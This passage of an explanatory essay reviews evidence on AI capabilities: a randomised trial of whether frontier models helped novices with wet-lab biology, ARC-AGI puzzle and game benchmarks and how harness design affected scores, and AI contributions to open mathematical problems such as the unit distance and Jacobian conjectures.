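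The experts in the survey also treated the test as practically important. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The two higher estimates are close, even though only the second scenario involves an actual ability to make a virus. The experts seem to have assumed that a model which could answer the questions would also enable people to do the work.

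### A trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that assumption in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the Internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

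The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals and equipment but no instructions. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks that together resemble making a virus. The virus was harmless.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the Internet group (6.6%) completed all three. One more success in the AI group and one fewer in the Internet group would have reversed the order, so the trial gives no reason to think that AI made the novices worse. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task.

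| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, and this difference was significant. The AI group also completed that task about six days sooner.

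Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main result proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than the measures they fixed in advance.

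The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from AI in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a modest one, which it was too small to detect reliably. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. If AI had really raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the increase. For a rise to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

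Many forecasters had expected a very large benefit. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the main result before it was known.

| Median prediction | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
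| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the furthest off, although the groups were so small that the ranking could be partly luck. The virologists greatly overestimated what novices could do even without AI. People who have done a task for years may forget how hard it was to learn, which is roughly what the idea of tacit knowledge would suggest.

The experts in the first survey expected AI to take much longer than it did to do well on the virology test, and the forecasters in the second expected AI to help novices much more than it did. The argument that AI will lack tacit knowledge because text doesn't cover it would have been wrong about the test and apparently right about the trial.

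### What held the novices back

The details of the trial fit the tacit-knowledge explanation less well than the main result does. Of the core tasks, growing cells seemed to depend most on tacit knowledge, since beginners traditionally learn clean technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. Yet more than half of the Internet group succeeded without a mentor or AI. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Much of this knowledge was missing from text but could be learned by watching videos, which a developer could also use as training data.

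Assembling DNA was much harder for the novices, and it was the only task on which the AI group did worse than the Internet group. Part of the difficulty was intellectual rather than manual, because participants had to analyse genetic sequences and choose the right materials. Hong and colleagues found that the models often got this wrong. The AI group asked for materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the correct ones.

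A later analysis of the participants' conversations with the models supports this. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, for SecureBio and RAND) reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A forecaster who relied on the tacit-knowledge argument would have been right about the trial's main result but partly wrong about the reason. The reason matters for later forecasts because better models can correct bad advice about materials even if no one finds a way to put manual skill into words.

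A model can outscore nearly all specialists on a very hard test and still often give bad advice. The virology test was meant to be very hard, and o3's score of 44% means that it got more than half of the questions wrong. An expert may notice a wrong answer and ask again, whereas a novice may spend a week acting on it.

The test also leaves out the work of forming a question, because experts wrote its questions with the right technical terms and the relevant details. In the trial, participants had to notice that something was wrong, work out what mattered and describe it. They decided what the model saw, which is part of what a harness does for an agent. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a picture is often the easiest way to show a model what has gone wrong.

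More practice with AI might have helped, since participants had only four hours of training with it. METR points out that trials like this may underestimate what people could do with the same models after learning to use them well. However, participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think AI was less helpful than they had thought in week two, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

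Someone who has a correct answer still has to do the physical work. Active Site compares the benchmarks to a driver's manual, which someone can memorise without being able to drive. In a long task, a person also has to get every stage right. Good advice at one stage makes people more likely to reach the next, as it did for the AI group at nearly every step, but it has little effect on the final success rate if most people fail at some other stage.

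### Newer laboratory tests

Several newer tests use material closer to daily laboratory work, and models score lower on them. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) collected 149 changes that scientists made to published methods during real experiments, and asked models to make suitable changes of their own. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Scores were still below the maximum when only the best of ten attempts counted. Training data probably cover published methods well and the later changes badly, because scientists often record such changes only in their own notebooks.

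OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test in which agents interpret raw data from 100 routine tasks. Many existing tests use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, but everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting results. GPT-6 Astra did better on the new test than GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI lists areas where models fall short.

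Both of these tests measure written answers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes AFMBench, which comes closer to measuring performance. AI agents had to plan experiments with an atomic-force microscope, operate it and analyse the results. Models that were good at answering questions about the field were not reliably good at this work. The agents operated the microscope directly rather than through a novice, so a beginner's clumsy questions can't explain the gap between knowing about the microscope and being able to use it.

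In a follow-up survey by Parry and colleagues, forecasters who had seen the result of the novice trial expected only slow improvement. Their median prediction was that 7% of an AI-assisted group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. These forecasts are about what people can do with AI in eight weeks, and they could be accurate even if AI improves much faster on written tests.

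## The ARC-AGI puzzles, built to lie outside the training data

Outsiders can't tell how much laboratory know-how was in the training data of a model that took the virology test. The AI researcher François Chollet tried to avoid this kind of problem by inventing tasks that no training data could contain. When he published *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019, programs had already beaten the best human players at Go, but a program can become superb at one game through enormous practice and be useless at everything else. Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns a new skill, instead of how well it performs one it has already practised.

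The paper came with a set of grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests on the puzzles. Its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other puzzles doesn't help, and that each puzzle gives too few examples to learn the rule statistically.

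### A small puzzle

Here is an invented puzzle, much smaller than most real ones. A 0 stands for an empty square, a 3 for green and a 6 for magenta.

| Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 | 6 0 0 |
| 0 0 6 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 | 3 0 3 |
| 0 0 0 | 3 0 6 | 0 6 0 | 0 6 0 | 0 0 0 |

Both examples fit the rule that coloured squares fall until they hit the bottom or another square. Example 1 also fits the rule "move every coloured square to the bottom row", but in Example 2 the green square stops above the magenta one. Example 2 also fits the rule "move a square down one row if there is room", but in Example 1 the green square drops two rows. Under the falling rule, the left-hand column of the test ends up with magenta in the middle and green at the bottom, and the green square on the right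 drops to the bottom. The rows of the answer are 0 0 0, 6 0 0 and 3 0 3.

The ARC-AGI puzzles require no special knowledge beyond a basic sense of objects, space and falling, but they combine these familiar concepts in new ways. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde points out that every concept in the public test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. Vakde trained a small model from scratch on the puzzles alone, and it solved 44% of the public test.

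### Scores from 2020 to 2026

Training language models on more text hardly improved their ARC-AGI-1 scores between 2020 and 2024. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a summary by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored higher than both models without using a language model, by searching through combinations of hand-written operations.

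Scores rose when systems began to use more computation on each puzzle. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest. Much of the progress came from test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples in the puzzle itself. That December, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The test puzzles were private, but OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, so the format was familiar. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, models that answer without such reasoning still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

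ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined more steps in each puzzle. People take about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% |
| 2020 | Contest winner, program search | ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% |
| 2024 | Best contest entry | ARC-AGI-1 | 55.5% |
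| December 2024 | o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% to 87.5% |
| 2025 | Contest winner, NVARC | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a harness by the company Poetiq | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% |
| December 2026 | Contest winner, Yi-Chia Chen | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |

Contest entries must run on limited hardware without an internet connection, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of commercial models. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize by scoring 91.25% on hidden puzzles. Three other teams also passed the 85% required to win, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

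### What ARC Prize claimed in December 2025

In its review of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) used these results to make a general argument about coverage. It wrote that AI reasoning depended on a model's knowledge, which it found strange because human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in the same way. It argued that companies could reliably automate a task if the model's training gave it enough knowledge of the field and the task supplied a signal that a computer could check.

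This claim is about the systems of that date. ARC Prize expected further progress as companies paid for more data and better checking, and thought its next test, ARC-AGI-3, would require new ideas.

Part of the evidence came from the successes of reasoning models, which in 2025 reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem in the final of a leading programming contest. Both fields have plentiful published material and checkable answers. If these two conditions nearly always occur together, we can't tell from these successes whether both are necessary. A better test would use a task with checkable answers but little coverage in the training data.

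ARC Prize found its other evidence when it tested Gemini 3 on ARC puzzles. The prompt presented grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or what the numbers stood for. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the colour code that ARC uses (as does the invented puzzle above). The code can't be worked out from the digits alone, so Gemini's training data evidently included a lot of ARC material.

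ARC Prize believed that this familiarity was helping models with both sets of puzzles, but it couldn't say how much, or whether Google had trained on such material on purpose. Knowing the colours doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule, but the *ARC-AGI-3* report describes how a developer could go much further. A model invents new puzzles and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the training data would cover the possible puzzles so densely that even a secret puzzle would closely resemble some of those in the data. NVARC's winning entry in 2025 openly used artificial puzzles in this way, though on a small scale.

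Some results in the same review fit the argument less well. A program called CompressARC has only 76,000 weights, which start out random, and it trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 test set, while GPT-4o, which was trained on much of the Internet, had solved 5% of the puzzles. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a system with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Neither system was pretrained, so coverage in the usual sense can't explain these scores. But people designed both systems for grid puzzles, and the designers' knowledge made up for some of the missing training.

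### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, came close to the better test. It consists of 135 small computer games that the Foundation's developers made for the test. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the keys do and how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The signal is checkable, because the game shows when the player has completed a level.

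The developers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and resemblances to existing games. They also considered two of their own games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate solutions took 100 lines each, a joint solution of 100 lines or fewer would mean the games were too similar.

The Foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. It made the private games harder and different from the public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation used only games that at least two of them completed.

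Scoring depends on the number of actions. For each completed level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first level makes up 1/15 of the score and the last makes up 5/15, so a player who matches the baseline on the first level and then gets stuck scores about 6.7%.

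A score of 100% is demanding because the baseline comes from a player at or just below the middle of the ranking of those who completed the level, so testers who got stuck don't lower it. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. A system that wins every game but takes three times the baseline number of actions scores only 11%, so a low score doesn't always mean that the AI failed to finish.

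### From below 1% to nearly 100%

The first results seemed to clearly support the coverage argument. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. A few months later, the same two models, run as agents, solved most of the exercises in several obscure programming languages.

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts. Most often, a model noticed that a key rotated an object but didn't work out what the rotation was for. Models also kept mistaking the new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about matching a key's shape and colour for Breakout, in which a bat and ball knock out bricks, and wasted its moves as a result. The models were following a pattern that was too common in their data, as were the image generators that drew every clock at ten past ten.

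The table gives scores on private games. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The other harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises old material when the record gets too long.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
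| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The September scores come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize. The December scores come from Faisal's report of the results the Foundation released on 4 December.

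### How much the harness had hidden

In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the 7.8% score "scandalous" for a model so good at mathematics and programming. OpenAI was also puzzled, so it examined the recorded attempts and described its findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

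In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same model in OpenAI's Codex, where it could keep notes and run code, and in their own harness, also called Schema. Together with the earlier tests, this gives four scores for one model on the same 25 public games.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| With reasoning kept and old material summarised | 38.3% |
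| Codex, with notes and code | 62.3% |
| Schema | 96.7% |

The model's weights were the same in every row, so new training can't account for the differences. The model already had much of the ability to play these games in July, but the official harness hid it.

Schema makes a model treat a game as a scientist might treat an experiment:

1. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
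2. The harness checks the program against every move so far and reports any mistakes.
3. The model searches for a plan inside the program, which costs no moves in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

Zeng and colleagues tested which parts mattered by removing them one at a time and running Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games.

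| Version of Schema | Score on the ten hardest games |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check against earlier moves | 62.3% |
| No tools for planning inside the program | 59.2% |
| Notes in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stop after a failed prediction | 52.4% |

Stopping automatically after a failed prediction mattered most. In one game, the player has to refuel at stations that work only once. Without the automatic stop, the model assumed it could use them again, made 42 more moves after its first failed prediction, and ran out of energy. Even in the weakest version, Opus 4.8 scored 52.4% on the hardest games, so no single part of Schema accounts for the result.

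This looks much like GPT-5.4's use of Python to write Brainfuck, because Schema turns an unfamiliar game into a familiar programming job. People supplied that strategy, though not the rules of any game, and a model that needs to be told how to investigate has learned less than one that works it out itself.

The harness might also suit only the games its designers could see. ARC Prize reports that in a harness built by researchers who had studied three of the games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Schema seems less narrow, because it raised scores on two other benchmarks. One was DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, where GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 11 of the 21 public games in a basic harness and 19 with Schema.

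### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Differences between harnesses can't explain the whole rise in scores between July and September. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the private games and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. In harnesses that let the models keep their reasoning, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and Astra scored at least 98% on the private ones. Those two harnesses weren't identical, but the private games are harder, so the second comparison probably understates the improvement between models.

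ARC Prize reports that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning moves. Schema had required earlier models to do something similar, but Astra did it without being told to. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort suggest that it could work out the games with moderate effort if it didn't have to keep starting again. In the standard harness, which didn't preserve its reasoning, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With its reasoning preserved, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% over the same range, so extra effort made almost no difference. At the maximum setting, the run that preserved reasoning also cost less, at about $17,000 compared with $26,000.

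In the standard harness, a model's notes have to contain everything it needs for the next move. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in this harness, which shows that a model can do well there too.

### Whether Astra had practised on similar games

It is still unclear whether OpenAI supplied the missing training data. The 25 public games had been available since March, and ARC Prize had offered preview games earlier. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them with reinforcement learning, since a computer can easily check whether the model has won. The Foundation calls this "domain-specific overfitting" and warned at launch that it would make scores misleading.

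Zeng and colleagues write that no model whose training data ends before the release of ARC-AGI-3 scores above 30% in the basic harness. This implies that Astra's training data runs past the release, but not that it includes anything about the games. The models tested with Schema apparently had earlier cut-off dates, and the best of them still reached 99.2% on the public games, so a high score probably didn't require material from after the release, at least with a good harness. However, a cut-off date is weak evidence of whether a model trained on artificial games, because a developer can make those at any time.

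Tests in other formats are more informative, because practice on coloured grids should help less with them. DiG-bench, whose games use short strings of letters, numbers and symbols, appeared in August, the month before ARC Prize published Astra's results, so there was little time to train on it. Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum effort in the basic harness, without Schema. This is fairly good evidence that Astra had learned something general about discovering rules.

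Astra was better than most people at short puzzle games, but it did less well than the best human players on MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms where the player collects up to 100 gems and has to discover how lifts, springs and ice work. Running in Codex, Astra found 23 gems, while the median among the 50 best human players was 29. But those players had spent an average of 37 hours on the game and taken about three times as many actions as Astra.

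General adaptation may also come from practice on similar games. A model that has trained on thousands of invented games may learn to try each key, change one thing at a time and abandon a theory that fails. Its training data would then include many examples of how to investigate a game, but none of the particular game in a test. The smaller models that got better at combining four or five writing skills after practising with two or three had learned something similar. Chollet's original question would then apply to the training as well, and we would have to ask how many practice games the model needed compared with a person. Nobody outside OpenAI can answer that for Astra.

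### What secret games can rule out

ARC Prize (2026) says that because some of the games are hidden, they "can't be memorized". This is largely right about the individual games, since a model can't have stored the winning moves for a game it has never had access to. The human testers needed no preparation either. The public games can be memorized, and to show this the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying moves that people had made.

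A model can learn what ARC-AGI-3 games have in common even if the test games are kept secret. Every game has the same grid size, a small set of controls, an easy first level and a fixed goal. A developer who knows this can prepare a model without seeing any of the private games. Making the private games different from the public ones reduces this advantage, but the developer can respond by making the practice games more varied.

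The secrecy is also incomplete. To test a commercial model, the Foundation has to send the games to the company's servers, so it uses a set of 55 that it calls semi-private and accepts a small risk of leaks. It reserves another 55 for the contest, where the entries run offline. In the contest results of 4 December, a team called Tufa Labs scored 72.56%. A leak through a company's servers is very unlikely to explain that score, but contestants design their systems for these games, so the score is weak evidence of general ability.

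### How the claim of December 2025 fared

ARC Prize had said that current systems reason well only where they have enough knowledge. From March to July 2026, low scores on ARC-AGI-3 seemed to confirm this. Tests in July then showed that the harness had caused some of the failures, and by September a model had learned the private games faster than most people do.

ARC Prize did not say in advance whether "enough knowledge" included general skills, such as programming and testing a hypothesis, or meant familiarity with the particular kind of task. If it included general skills, the claim can survive, since Astra surely had them. But GPT-5.4 also had enough knowledge in March, at least for programming, so a forecaster could not have used the claim to predict its score of 0.2%. If "enough knowledge" meant familiarity with the kind of task, the claim did predict the low scores, and Astra's results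 are strong evidence against it unless OpenAI had trained Astra on many similar games.

ARC Prize regards Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not as artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as a person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calling the model a "meaningful step change", including in how efficiently it learns new environments. ARC Prize also notes that its games are small and predictable, with fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

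### ARC-AGI-4 and the invention gap

The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will focus on what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require inventing a new idea instead of applying known ones. The organisers accept that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, and cite recent AI proofs as examples. Their focus on invention implies that AI will do much worse when it has to come up with the concept itself. Gangloff's argument about new types of mathematical object suggests the same.

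It is unclear how a benchmark could measure this. If the designers write a puzzle with a known solution, the idea can be new only to the system being tested, and a company could again prepare its models with thousands of similar puzzles. An open-ended task might produce an answer that is new to everyone, but someone would then have to judge whether it is a new idea or an unfamiliar mixture of old ones.

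A low score at launch would be compatible both with models doing worse for now and with their never catching up. On ARC-AGI-3, the low scores lasted less than six months. To make the prediction checkable, the Foundation would have to say before the launch what score would count against it, by what date, and whether the model may keep its own reasoning.

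## Mathematics with no solution to copy

Nobody knows the answer to an open problem in mathematics, so no training set can contain it, whereas the designers of a secret puzzle know its answer, so it could leak. If language models can only do what their training data demonstrate, they should never solve an open problem. In early 2025, they struggled even with new problems written for school students.

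### Olympiad problems in 2025

By 2025, the best models matched top contestants in competitions that require only a final number, but their proofs were much worse. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. Experienced competitors marked each model's proofs out of a total of 42 points. A May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 12.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, and seven of the eleven models averaged 2 points or less.

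The models often tried the same wrong strategy in every attempt, and they treated a pattern in a few small cases as a proof. Together with the falling scores on GSM-Symbolic, these failures looked like memorisation, but Petrov and colleagues also found signs of a narrower cause. Reinforcement learning had rewarded models for a clearly marked final answer, so they had practised finding answers more than proving them. For example, one model correctly worked out that every even number solved a problem but gave only 2 as its final answer.

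In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires full proofs. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) lists both announcements. The results came from newer systems, but new training may not explain all of the improvement. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites a paper titled "Gemini 2.5 pro capable of winning gold at imo 2025". Gemini 2.5 Pro had averaged 10.3 points on the American problems. The two contests set different problems, but the title suggests that the model already had much of the ability and that its performance depended on how people ran it.

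Olympiad problems are a weak test of the claim that models will never do something absent from their training data. Each problem is new, but its setters already have a solution that uses standard methods, and many worked solutions to similar problems are online.

### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture is about how many pairs in a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine dots, which make 8 such pairs when arranged in a row and 12 when arranged in a three-by-three grid.

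A large grid can do better if the unit is longer than the spacing. In a grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has 4 others at distance 1. But it has 12 others at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Four lie straight along the rows and columns, and eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. If we shrink the grid until 5 becomes the new unit, most points have 12 partners instead of 4. By choosing such distances carefully, Erdős arranged *n* points so that the number of pairs was about

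n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and most experts agreed.

The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed positive number. The original proof gave no value for δ, but the mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ could be 0.014.

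The proof starts from Erdős's grid. Each point of the grid can represent a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. There are many richer number systems of this kind, whose members form grids in higher dimensions. Flattening a suitable piece of such a grid onto the plane gives a set of points with a great many pairs one unit apart.

In Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Sawin explains why people had missed the disproof. The natural way to extend Erdős's method is to choose one number system and take more and more of its points. This gives Erdős's result again whichever system one chooses, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. The model instead kept the region's size fixed and used systems of ever higher dimension. Older theorems by Golod and Shafarevich guarantee that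 suitable systems exist.

OpenAI's staff gave the model a collection of Erdős's problems, and it produced this proof without further help. The model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, two people verified the proof for OpenAI. Nine outside mathematicians then studied it and wrote a simpler, more general version. *Automation Without Understanding* also cites a computer-checked version, announced eight days after the result.

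The model had no solution to copy, and most of what people had written about the problem supported the wrong answer. A system that followed the most common pattern in its data would have tried to prove Erdős right. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, reports that the model instead spent most of its reasoning looking for a counterexample.

### A counterexample anyone can check

Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials. The conjecture says that if such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, then it never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are. (More exactly, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant must be a constant other than zero.)

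Terence Tao gives the new map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. It takes three numbers to three numbers:

- first output: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second output: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third output: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map meets the condition. But the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It is also false in higher dimensions, but still open in two.

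The map is quick to check but was hard to find, because more than a thousand coefficients in the determinant have to cancel and the three polynomials have only a few hundred coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to find such a map.

Mathematicians later found a simpler way to understand it. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) has three such factorisations, depending on which factor is the linear one, so three different inputs give the same output. But a small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so near any one of these pairs it is still clear which root belongs to the linear factor. The map built from this multiplication therefore keeps neighbouring points apart while sending some distant ones to the same place. The remaining difficulty is cutting it down to three dimensions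 in the right way, and Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why that works.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026) checked the example with a computer and report that the announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. A couple of days after the discovery, Cook (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026) asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that no counterexample existed.

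### Reading the input of a quantum computer

A disproof needs only one counterexample, which a long search may find by luck. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in the late 2000s, needed a proof that covers every case. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer queries to the data than an ordinary computer.

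PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), by the startup Physical Superintelligence, explains the conjecture with a dial connected to on-off switches. The dial always reads between 0 and 1. In one example, its reading is

0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

where each x is 1 if that switch is on and 0 if it is off. The influence of a switch is the change it makes, squared and averaged over all settings. Switch 4 always changes the reading by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Switch 1 changes it by 0.2, but only when switch 2 is on, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture says that if the reading varies and each term involves only a few switches, then at least one switch must have a substantial influence, even if there are billions of switches. An ordinary computer can then predict a quantum computer's answer by repeatedly reading the most influential bit.

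PSI's system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August studied the argument and began writing a shorter explanation. Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Ambainis, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that people would very likely have proved it eventually.

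### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below a million. A standard formula called the logarithmic integral estimates about 78,628, an error of about 130. The hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on that error. For every *x* from 2,657 upwards, the error is less than

√x × ln x / (8π)

which is about 550 when *x* is a million. Checking more numbers can't prove this, because there are always larger ones.

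In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis but had found a related result. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof made with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what.

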